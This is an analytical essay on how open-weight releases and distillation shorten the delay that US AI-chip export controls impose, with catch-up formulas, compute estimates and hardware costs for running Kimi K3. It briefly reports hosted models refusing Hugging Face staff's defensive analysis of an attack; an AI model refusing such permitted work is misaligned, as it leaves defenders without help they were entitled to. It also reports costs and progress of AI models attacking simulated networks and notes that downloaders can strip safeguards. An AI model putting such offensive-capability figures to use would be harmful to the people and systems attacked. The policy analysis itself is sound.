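# How open-weight releases and distillation shorten the delay that chip controls can impose

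## Chip controls, fixed capabilities and what delay means

Export controls on AI chips are legal limits on who may buy, or in some cases rent, the specialised processors that developers use to build large AI models. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022 and has revised them many times since, mainly to restrict Chinese companies. Where the controls work, they do so because building a leading model takes enormous computing power and a handful of firms, most of them American or dependent on American technology, design and make the best chips. A government that restricts those chips can hope to delay when a rival gets a model of a given ability.

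Open-weight releases and distillation shorten the delay that chip controls can impose. Some developers publish finished models for anyone to download, and some train new models on the outputs of stronger ones. Either way, an actor can get a capable model with much less computing power than the original developer used.

### Training, inference and chips

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A developer finds these weights through training. Computers go through huge quantities of text, repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the actual text and slightly adjusting the weights. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce answers, during which the weights stay fixed.

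Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Many leading developers keep their weights private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive the outputs. A model whose weights are kept private is called closed.

Compute, the processing power used in training and inference, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). At that rate, one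 H100 would need about 128 years to train R1, and a thousand would need 47 days. Training would take longer in practice, since H100s reached only 70 to 75% of their peak in the benchmark trials that Blablová and Rahman cite.

Raw speed is only part of what makes a chip "advanced". The chip also has to fetch data from its memory quickly, or the processor sits idle, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains. Thousands of chips can work as one machine only if they exchange data fast enough. Nvidia's own links between chips carry up to 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for a common older standard. Many slower chips are therefore a poor substitute for a cluster of good ones, though they still have some use.

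The final training run also accounts for a minority of an AI lab's compute spending. According to Epoch AI, most of the spending goes to experiments, including tests of whether a new method still works at larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's total capacity at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023, with roughly half of the 2025 capacity used for research and training and half for serving users.

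### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's later summary in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market that fell under the thresholds, and BIS revised the rules in October 2023. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes this requirement as still in force in 2026. BIS added further restrictions in December 2024, set out in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements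 to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

Since then, policy has both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that also covered the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began to require licences for the H20, one of Nvidia's slower chips for China, which froze orders. In July Nvidia announced that it would get the licences. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, to commercial buyers in China.

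The controls left a gap, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one abroad. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported, for example, that a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was using the chips in a Norwegian data centre run by the British firm Nscale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, is aimed at this gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered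 there. BIS decides on applications case by case, so the rule is not a flat ban.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100, at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 758 H100s, or 333 of the newer B200s. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway would come to about six times the threshold. Data centres that operate as a linked whole count together. The requirement also applies when a data centre that already has its chips starts serving such customers above the threshold. Centres that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to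 get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next, and this exemption might cover some of ByteDance's use. The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transaction. Other provisions tighten the checks on foreign chip designers who order from advanced factories and formally repeal the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights.

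The threshold is far below what frontier developers use, so a company that stays just under it cannot keep up with OpenAI. Such a company could still, on paper, reproduce the final training run of R1, the model that alarmed Washington in early 2025. By the arithmetic above, 758 H100s could repeat a run of that size in about two months at peak speed, and in several months at realistic speeds. It is too early to judge how much the rule will slow anyone, but *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that people familiar with two Chinese labs expect delays.

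### How large the compute gap is

Epoch AI estimates from spending that leading Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of leading American ones. In 2025, the US developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio of total US compute to total Chinese compute at about nine to one.

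Other counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) count by where the chips end up, and report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts by owner, and reports that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, a falling share. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, puts the United States at 74% of high-end capacity and China at 14%. Rented and smuggled chips make all of these figures less precise. A count by location assigns the Norwegian B200s to Norway, and Blablová and Rahman think it likely that smugglers have brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China. The ratio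 of US to Chinese compute is probably between five and fifteen to one, depending on the definition, and tenfold is a fair round number for the leading labs.

Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap has not changed much so far, and it sees little chance of the gap narrowing much within two or three years.

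### Two aims

US officials have justified the controls in two ways, often together. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the October 2023 revision, BIS wrote that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in technology, and that controlling these chips is critical for preventing or limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. Progress toward these two goals has to be measured differently.

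The first aim is to keep a rival behind the frontier, meaning the best models that exist at any moment. The frontier moves, so success depends on the distance between the two sides. If both sides double their abilities and the distance stays the same, the policy has still worked.

The second is to postpone a fixed capability, such as completing a particular simulated network attack. This level of ability stays the same as the best models improve, so an actor's distance from the frontier doesn't matter. The delay is how much later the actor first gains the capability than it would have without the controls. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so any figure for the delay is partly an estimate.

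A test from autumn 2026 shows that a developer can trail the frontier and still release a model with a dangerous capability. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025, and it and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. Judged by Zhipu's distance from the frontier, the controls look successful, however much of the gap they caused. But Zhipu publishes the weights of its GLM models. Bogaart and colleagues report that one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, with no human help, for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. Anthropic's newest model was setting records at the time, but anyone able to download and run GLM 5.3 could still get this capability.

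Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with little compute might make up for it: inventing better methods than its richer rivals, copying their methods, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first could take the lab past the frontier, and Epoch AI doubts that all three together would offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. That is fairly reassuring for a government worried about losing its lead, but much less so for one worried about a specific kind of attack, because an attacker only needs to reach a level of capability that the leading labs have already passed.

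A lead still has some value for the second aim, because while only a few developers have a capability, defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. How much value depends on how long the lead lasts and how fast the repairs spread. In the Firefox case, the repairs existed but had not spread.

### Two routes around the cost of training

In an open-weight release, a developer puts the weights of a trained model online for anyone to download. Recipients don't have to train the model, so they need only enough compute to run it, plus a little more to adapt it to a new purpose. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor their use, and users can remove built-in safeguards. Chip controls can still affect how many copies someone runs and how fast, but they no longer determine whether that person has the model.

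Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so an ordinary API account can be enough. The developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it on, but avoids much of the trial and error that went into the teacher. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes adversarial when a developer uses it against the teacher's terms of use, typically at large scale and through disguised accounts. A lab can also combine distillation with an open-weight release by distilling a closed model and then publishing the student's weights.

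### Whose delay

The length of the delay depends on the actor. A rival state's leading labs (in this debate, nearly always China's) have engineers, money and a stock of chips. They would train their own frontier models if they could get enough compute, so the controls limit them directly. They are also best placed to rent chips abroad or distil at scale.

Among other states and companies, some can buy advanced chips freely, and others, such as buyers in the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out, now need a licence. Many never meant to train a frontier model and would be content with a hosted or downloaded one, so a limit on large training clusters barely affects their plans.

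Criminals and small groups could not have trained a frontier model under any export regime. Chip controls affect them mainly indirectly, by slowing the labs whose weights they would otherwise download. That effect may be real, because Epoch AI points out that the developers of open models and the Chinese AI companies are largely the same firms. But it lasts only until another developer in any country publishes a model that is good enough.

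## Calculating the delay when a capability can arrive by several routes

The simplest case is an actor that can get a capability only by training its own model. Suppose a leading developer finishes the first model with that capability, using C operations of training compute, and at that moment the actor can afford a training run of only C/k. Two things then change in the actor's favour. Its compute grows by a factor G a year, and better methods and data cut the compute that the capability requires by a factor A a year. After t years the actor can afford (C/k) × Gᵗ operations and needs C/Aᵗ. The two are equal when (GA)ᵗ = k, so the actor catches up after

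t = ln k / ln(GA) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Catching up here means reaching the level the leader had at the start, and the leader will have advanced since then. The controls may account for only part of the wait, because the actor might have had less compute than the leader even without them. If the compute gap is k₁ with controls and would have been k₀ without them, and G and A are the same either way, the controls add ln(k₁/k₀) / ln(GA) years.

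Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, each doubling of the gap adds the same amount of time. If A is 3 and G is 2, a doubling adds 4.6 months, whether the gap goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. An actor that gets no new chips, and so has no growth in compute, can still close a tenfold gap in 25 months if A is 3.

### How efficiency gains spread a capability

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same process in terms of money. Hardware prices determine how many computing operations a given sum can buy, and training methods determine how much performance a given number of operations produces. Both amounts increase over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

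Such improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more actors can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let a given budget buy more performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect, and this keeps the biggest spenders ahead. The paper illustrates both effects with an imaginary "Capability X" and three actors with fixed budgets. The largest investor reaches X first, followed by a mid-sized company and then an individual. By the time the individual reaches X, the largest investor has gone well past it.

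Pilz and colleagues describe a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors, during which governments can regulate and developers can build defences. Chip controls aimed at a fixed capability are meant to lengthen that period.

Two complications work in the controls' favour. Leaders have raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens k. Frontier labs have also become reluctant to publish their methods, so a follower may get an improvement late, through leaks, through staff who change jobs or by rediscovering it. A third complication works against the controls. In the basic model, each actor can use only what it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues later drop that assumption, since actors can also rent an AI model through an API, download published weights or steal unpublished ones.

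### How fast the required compute falls

Published estimates of A run from 3 to 60 a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range, roughly 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. The estimates differ partly because there is little data and partly because people are measuring different things.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, it estimates how much capability extra compute adds when the method stays the same, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in four sizes with one recipe. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. Separate estimates from the three generations gave factors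 of 4 to 20, or 1 to 50 after allowing for statistical error.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates more directly how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. For each level of capability, Scher identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a sixteenfold fall per year, and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer model came seven and a half months later and beat the older one with about a tenth of the training compute.

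A critic in the comments objected that the method relied on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute for their capabilities. When Scher repeated the calculation without them, the average fell from nearly 60× to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×, so that objection mostly fails. The critic's other objection, that newer models have often been trained for the benchmarks and so look more efficient than they are, is harder to dismiss. Scher's overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

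The two methods also measure different things. Scher measures how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has it, including with help from existing models, such as distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Anyone who puts Scher's figure into the formula and then adds distillation as a separate route will therefore count some of the same compute savings twice.

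Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys this work and gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. An actor with a tenfold gap whose own compute doubles every year would catch up in 20 months if A is 2, 9 months if A is 10, and 6 months if A is 50. The efficiency estimates span a factor of 25, while the catch-up times span a factor of a little over three, which is still a large uncertainty for anyone setting policy.

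DeepSeek's R1 fits the higher figures better. Epoch AI's guess, which it calls speculative, is that OpenAI's o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, took ten times as much training compute as R1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks within months, whereas with A at 3, a tenfold fall in required compute should take about two years. DeepSeek may have had help from distillation, though, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of better methods.

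Using a single value of A for everyone is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If other innovations behave the same way, an actor with less compute gains less from each, so its A is lower than the leader's. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of what R1 took, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in training runs as large as R1's.

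Chip controls probably do little to slow the discovery of new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Researchers with no more than eight H100s could have developed half of them.

### Growth in compute, and the experiments a follower can skip

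Figures on G are better for leaders than for actors under controls. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and that the world's total stock tripled that year. Chinese companies' share of chips has been falling, so the stock they own must have grown more slowly than the world total. A doubling each year is a reasonable guess for a Chinese lab, but only a guess, and chips rented abroad could raise the rate.

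The right k depends on who is catching up with whom. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from demand that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, and a separate estimate from supply is almost identical. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. China's chips are spread over many companies and uses, so any one Chinese lab has far less compute than OpenAI. If the state could pool those chips for one project, it might have no compute gap with a single American lab.

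A follower may also need less compute than the leader used, because it can skip some of the leader's experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. In principle, a follower that knew exactly what to do could skip the rest, which would cancel out a tenfold disadvantage in budget. If it could skip only half of the rest, the tenfold gap would shrink to an effective 5.5, and with A at 3 and G at 2 it would catch up in 11 months instead of 15.

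In practice, followers still seem to experiment a lot. Final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Zhipu AI and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without one family of video models, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the company skipped experiments. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Their figures also measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments' share of operations is somewhat smaller than their share of spending.

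A lab that knows what worked still needs time to catch up. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a lab that learned every detail of a new model on the day it came out would have to train its own, which might take three months.

### Adding the other routes

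An actor with several ways to get a capability gets it by the fastest one. The delay from controls is therefore the earliest arrival date with controls minus the earliest arrival date without them.

The following example uses assumed inputs, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, to show how much this can matter. A is 3, G is 2, and the actor has a tenth of the leader's compute under controls and would have had half without them. Distillation cuts the compute the actor needs fourfold, but collecting the leader's outputs and training on them takes at least three months from when the actor gets access to the leader's model. Another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model five months after the leader's. The five-month figure has some basis, since the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

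| Routes open to the actor | Arrival with controls | Arrival without controls | Delay due to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training | 15.4 months | 4.6 months | 10.8 months |
| Own training or distillation | 6.1 months | 3.0 months | 3.1 months |
| Own training or open release | 5.0 months | 4.6 months | 0.4 months |
| All three | 5.0 months | 3.0 months | 2.0 months |

If the actor can only train its own model, the controls delay it by about 11 months. Distillation shrinks the compute gap from tenfold to 2.5-fold, which closes in about six months. Without controls, the actor would have more than enough compute to distil on the first day and would only have to wait the three-month minimum. With distillation, the controls therefore add about three months. The minimum doesn't apply to independent training, because a lab may have started its own run long before the leader finished.

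The open release has a larger effect. Under controls, the actor gives up on training and downloads the released model in month 5. Without controls, it would have finished its own model about eleven days earlier, so the controls delay it by only that long. If the release had come before month 4.6, the controls would have caused no delay.

In the last row, adding distillation to the open release raises the delay from 0.4 months to 2. The actor under controls still gets the model soonest by downloading it, so distillation doesn't change when it gets the capability. Without controls, the same actor would finish sooner with distillation, in month 3. An extra route can therefore make controls look more effective, even though nobody under controls gets the capability any later.

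Raising A from 3 to 10, Epoch AI's best guess, cuts the delay from 10.8 months to 6.4 when the actor can only train its own model, and from 3.1 months to 0.9 when it can also distil. In the second case, with A at 10, an actor under controls gets the capability by distilling after 3.7 months, while without controls it trains its own model in 2.8 months, less than the three-month minimum for distillation. (An A of 10 may already include some distillation, so 0.9 could be too low.) When the alternative is the open release, raising A increases the delay from 0.4 months to 2.2, because the uncontrolled actor would finish in under three months while the controlled one would still wait until month 5. The release date matters at least as much as A. If the release came after 12 months and A were still 3, the controls would add over seven months.

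### When controls also postpone the release

The example treats the release date as fixed, but chip controls often affect the developer that publishes the weights, because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs that are short of chips.

Suppose the lab behind the month-5 release would have published in month 2 if it could have bought all the chips it wanted. An actor that can either train its own model or download the release then gets the capability in month 5 with controls and month 2 without them, so the delay is three months instead of 0.4. A criminal group that could never have trained a model also waits three months longer.

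This indirect delay lasts only until some developer releases a comparable model. If a developer with plenty of chips does so in month 4, the delay falls to two months. Meta and OpenAI are developers of this kind, and they have released the weights of Llama 3.1 and the gpt-oss models respectively. A lab short of chips can also distil, which makes its release date less sensitive to the controls. And as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out, controls may slow the training of future substitutes but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained.

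### Random arrival times and who waits longest

Nobody knows the arrival dates in advance, and Commey's model treats them as random. Commey studies a developer's decision to withhold its own AI system, not chip controls, but the acquisition part of the model applies to any restriction that leaves other routes open.

In that model each route has a constant success rate of λ (lambda) per year. An actor's chance of succeeding by a given route in the next week is the same however long it has already waited, and its average wait is 1/λ years. If the routes are independent, their rates add. An actor pursuing two routes that would each take a year on average waits an average of six months for the first to succeed.

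In the worked example, controls add more delay if the arrival dates are random instead of fixed. The actor's own training still takes an average of 15.4 months with controls and 4.6 without, and the open release still takes an average of 5. The average time until the first of these succeeds is then 3.8 months with controls and 2.4 without. The controls therefore add 1.4 months, compared with 0.4 when the dates were fixed, because the release sometimes comes late, and then it matters whether the actor could have trained its own model.

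Commey's main concern is who waits longer for a substitute when a model is withheld. The paper compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with defenders, such as the many people who maintain and protect software. In its baseline, adversaries acquire a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait 1.05 and 1.43 years on average, respectively. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

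Commey's Proposition 1 adds up the time each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. Under restriction, a group gets a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate release would have given it, where λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes and ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 73% and defenders 67%. Adversaries get a larger share than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

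Proposition 2 instead measures the effect of release at a fixed date. Without release, the chance that a group still lacks the capability after t years is e^(−λt), so immediate release would raise its chance of having the capability by that amount. After one year, the increase would be 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, the group that finds substitutes more slowly gains more from release.

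The adversaries could just as well be the slower group. In one of Commey's counterexamples, adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, and release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. The result can also reverse if attackers get several times as much out of the model as defenders do. Casual attackers, who have almost no other route, gain nearly the full benefit of any release. Commey therefore doesn't treat either proposition as a case for publishing weights.

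Defenders sometimes depend on open weights. After AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff asked hosted commercial models to analyse the attack, but they refused because the material looked like offensive hacking. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

Chip controls that postpone open releases could therefore also delay defenders. Suppose that controls cut the rate of open releases in Commey's baseline, lowering both groups' rates by 0.2. The defenders' average wait grows by about seven months and the adversaries' by about three, because adversaries have more alternatives. If the adversary is a state whose own labs the controls target, its wait grows by more, because its other routes slow down too.

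The assumption that routes are independent is doubtful. The release of one frontier model gives distillers a teacher and shows every other lab that its capabilities are achievable. A distilled model may then become the next open release. Routes that depend on the same events tend to succeed or fail together, so the first success comes later than adding their rates would imply. In the extreme case, if two routes each take a year on average and always succeed on the same day, the average wait for the first success is still a year, whereas it would be six months if they were independent.

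Both propositions concern each group's waiting time separately, so they hold even if adversaries and defenders are waiting for the same download. Links between the groups do change how often one side has the capability while the other lacks it. With independent waits at the baseline rates, adversaries get the capability first 58% of the time. If both sides are mostly waiting for the same public release, they will often get it on the same day.

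Constant rates are a worse fit. An actor whose own training takes 15.4 months on average would, at a constant rate, have an 18% chance of finishing in the first three months. Under the compute formula, its chance in those months is zero because it doesn't yet have enough compute for the run, and the chance rises sharply as its compute approaches what the capability needs. Commey suggests replacing the exponential distribution with others, such as the Weibull, whose rate can rise or fall over time.

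The test in Proposition 1 doesn't work if rates change over time, because neither group has a single rate to compare. Adversaries who distil might get nothing for three months and then succeed quickly, while defenders slowly gain vetted access from the first week. Defenders would be ahead after two months and adversaries perhaps after a year, so which group is ahead would depend on the date a government cares about. Choosing between these cases would take data on how long sophisticated actors need to obtain an adequate substitute, which Commey lists first among the quantities that remain unmeasured.

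## How much compute is still needed once weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model's weights skips the training but still has to store the file, load it into the memory of suitable chips and pay for the computation behind every answer. Adapting the model to a new purpose takes more compute. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is close to the worst case for hardware needs, because it was the largest open-weight model in the world when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, but K3's hardware needs are better documented.

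### The training run that a downloader avoids

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Most of them sit in small sub-networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model uses only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, plus some parts that are always active. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, therefore lists 104 billion "activated" parameters as well as the 2.8 trillion total. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the activated number determines most of the computation per token.

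A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, and calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations.

Moonshot published K3's active parameter count (N) but not the number of tokens it was trained on (D). According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese guide to K3's training, *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, the company also did not disclose the number or type of chips or how many hours they ran. The paper *Kimi K2* (2025) gives both N and D for an earlier model, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. Training that model therefore took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1. If K3 was trained on the same number of tokens, it took about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot increased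 the tokens in proportion to the active parameters, to about 50 trillion, it took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A report about Moonshot's chips allows a rough check of the estimate. The Next Web, relaying a Bloomberg story, reports that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied that, but did not deny the deal. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100. Assuming they ran at 40% of that speed, 20,000 H200s would finish the smaller run in 14 days and the larger in 46. Both are plausible lengths for a training run, so the estimate is probably not far off.

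Anyone who downloads the weights also skips the experiments that came before the final training run. If those experiments took up the same share of Moonshot's research compute as Epoch AI estimates for Zhipu AI, developing the model took about eight times as much compute as the final run alone.

### Storing and loading one copy

Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its parameters at 4 bits each, or half a byte. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters take 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten H200s at 141 gigabytes each.

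The real file is larger, at 1,561 gigabytes according to Spheron, a company that rents out chips, so holding it takes at least twelve H200s. One reason is that only the experts use 4-bit numbers. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) say in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters are 4-bit. Storing the other 55 billion at 16 bits adds about 80 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* shows that the 4-bit format also needs a scaling factor for every 32 numbers. These factors add about another 80 gigabytes.

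Storage is the smallest expense. The weights fit on a single two-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in three and a half hours.

Memory is a much larger requirement. Holding K3 takes twelve H200s, and because AI chips usually come in servers of eight, that means two servers, a set-up that vLLM's developers have tested. For newer hardware, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs. Eight B200s have 25 gigabytes too little memory. Featherless says the hardware costs $740,000, though it sells hosted access to K3 and so has a reason to make ownership look expensive. Fortune (2026) points out that most users would rent instead.

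These are minimum configurations. NVIDIA's instructions call for 32 H200s or 16 GB200s, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips because the model runs more efficiently when it is spread over a large, tightly connected group. The chips need not be American. DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend chips supported K3 at release.

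Each request also takes up working memory, which holds the model's record of the text so far. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer calculates that a request needs at least 222 mebibytes plus 27 kibibytes per token. That comes to about 3 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens and 29 gigabytes for the million tokens K3 can handle. Eight B300s have 743 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough in principle for almost 250 requests of 100,000 tokens or 25 of a million. Real systems handle fewer because the software also needs memory and may keep duplicate records on several chips. Even so, one copy of K3 can run many agents at once.

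Sixteen H200s are less than a thousandth of the reported training cluster. Even if they had enough memory for training, they would take about 49 years to complete the smaller of the two estimated runs.

### What each use costs

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, since the weights don't need adjusting. For K3, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An agent that works through 100 million tokens would use 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about two millionths of the smaller training estimate. Long inputs increase this total, and reusing earlier results reduces it.

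The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has priced runs of this length. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one kind of test, a model attacks a simulated computer network unaided, using up to 100 million tokens. The other kind consists of short tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program.

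| What AISI priced | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attack run | GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.6: $85 |
| One 100-million-token attack run | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5: $85 |
| One solved task | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One solved task | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |

An attack run may fail, and the cheaper runs are not as good as the more expensive ones. AISI tested models on an undefended simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and V4-Pro got less far. The task prices are a fairer comparison because they cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. But the two pairs solved different sets of tasks, so the $15.17 and $12.50 figures don't show that Opus 4.6 is the more expensive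 model.

The figures are also based on the developers' advertised prices, while AISI ran the open models through other providers. A hosting company spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. Someone who wants to keep an attack private might avoid hosts and rent whole machines, paying for them even when they are idle. Featherless advertises a dedicated set-up of four AMD chips for an agent workload on GLM 5.2 at $7,592 a month, as much as 165 attack runs cost in AISI's table. A criminal group could afford that, and the cost per run would be low if it kept the chips busy.

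### What tuning costs

Changing all of a model's weights takes far more memory than running it. Training requires a more precise copy of each parameter and running averages that guide the next adjustment. Feng and Bertoncini, whose company Applied Compute sells tuning as a service, found that a saved training state for K3 takes up 28 terabytes, which is ten bytes per parameter and 18 times the size of the released file. Ordinary server memory can hold much of this, but the 16-bit working copy of the weights takes 5.56 terabytes and would alone fill the memory of about 20 B300s.

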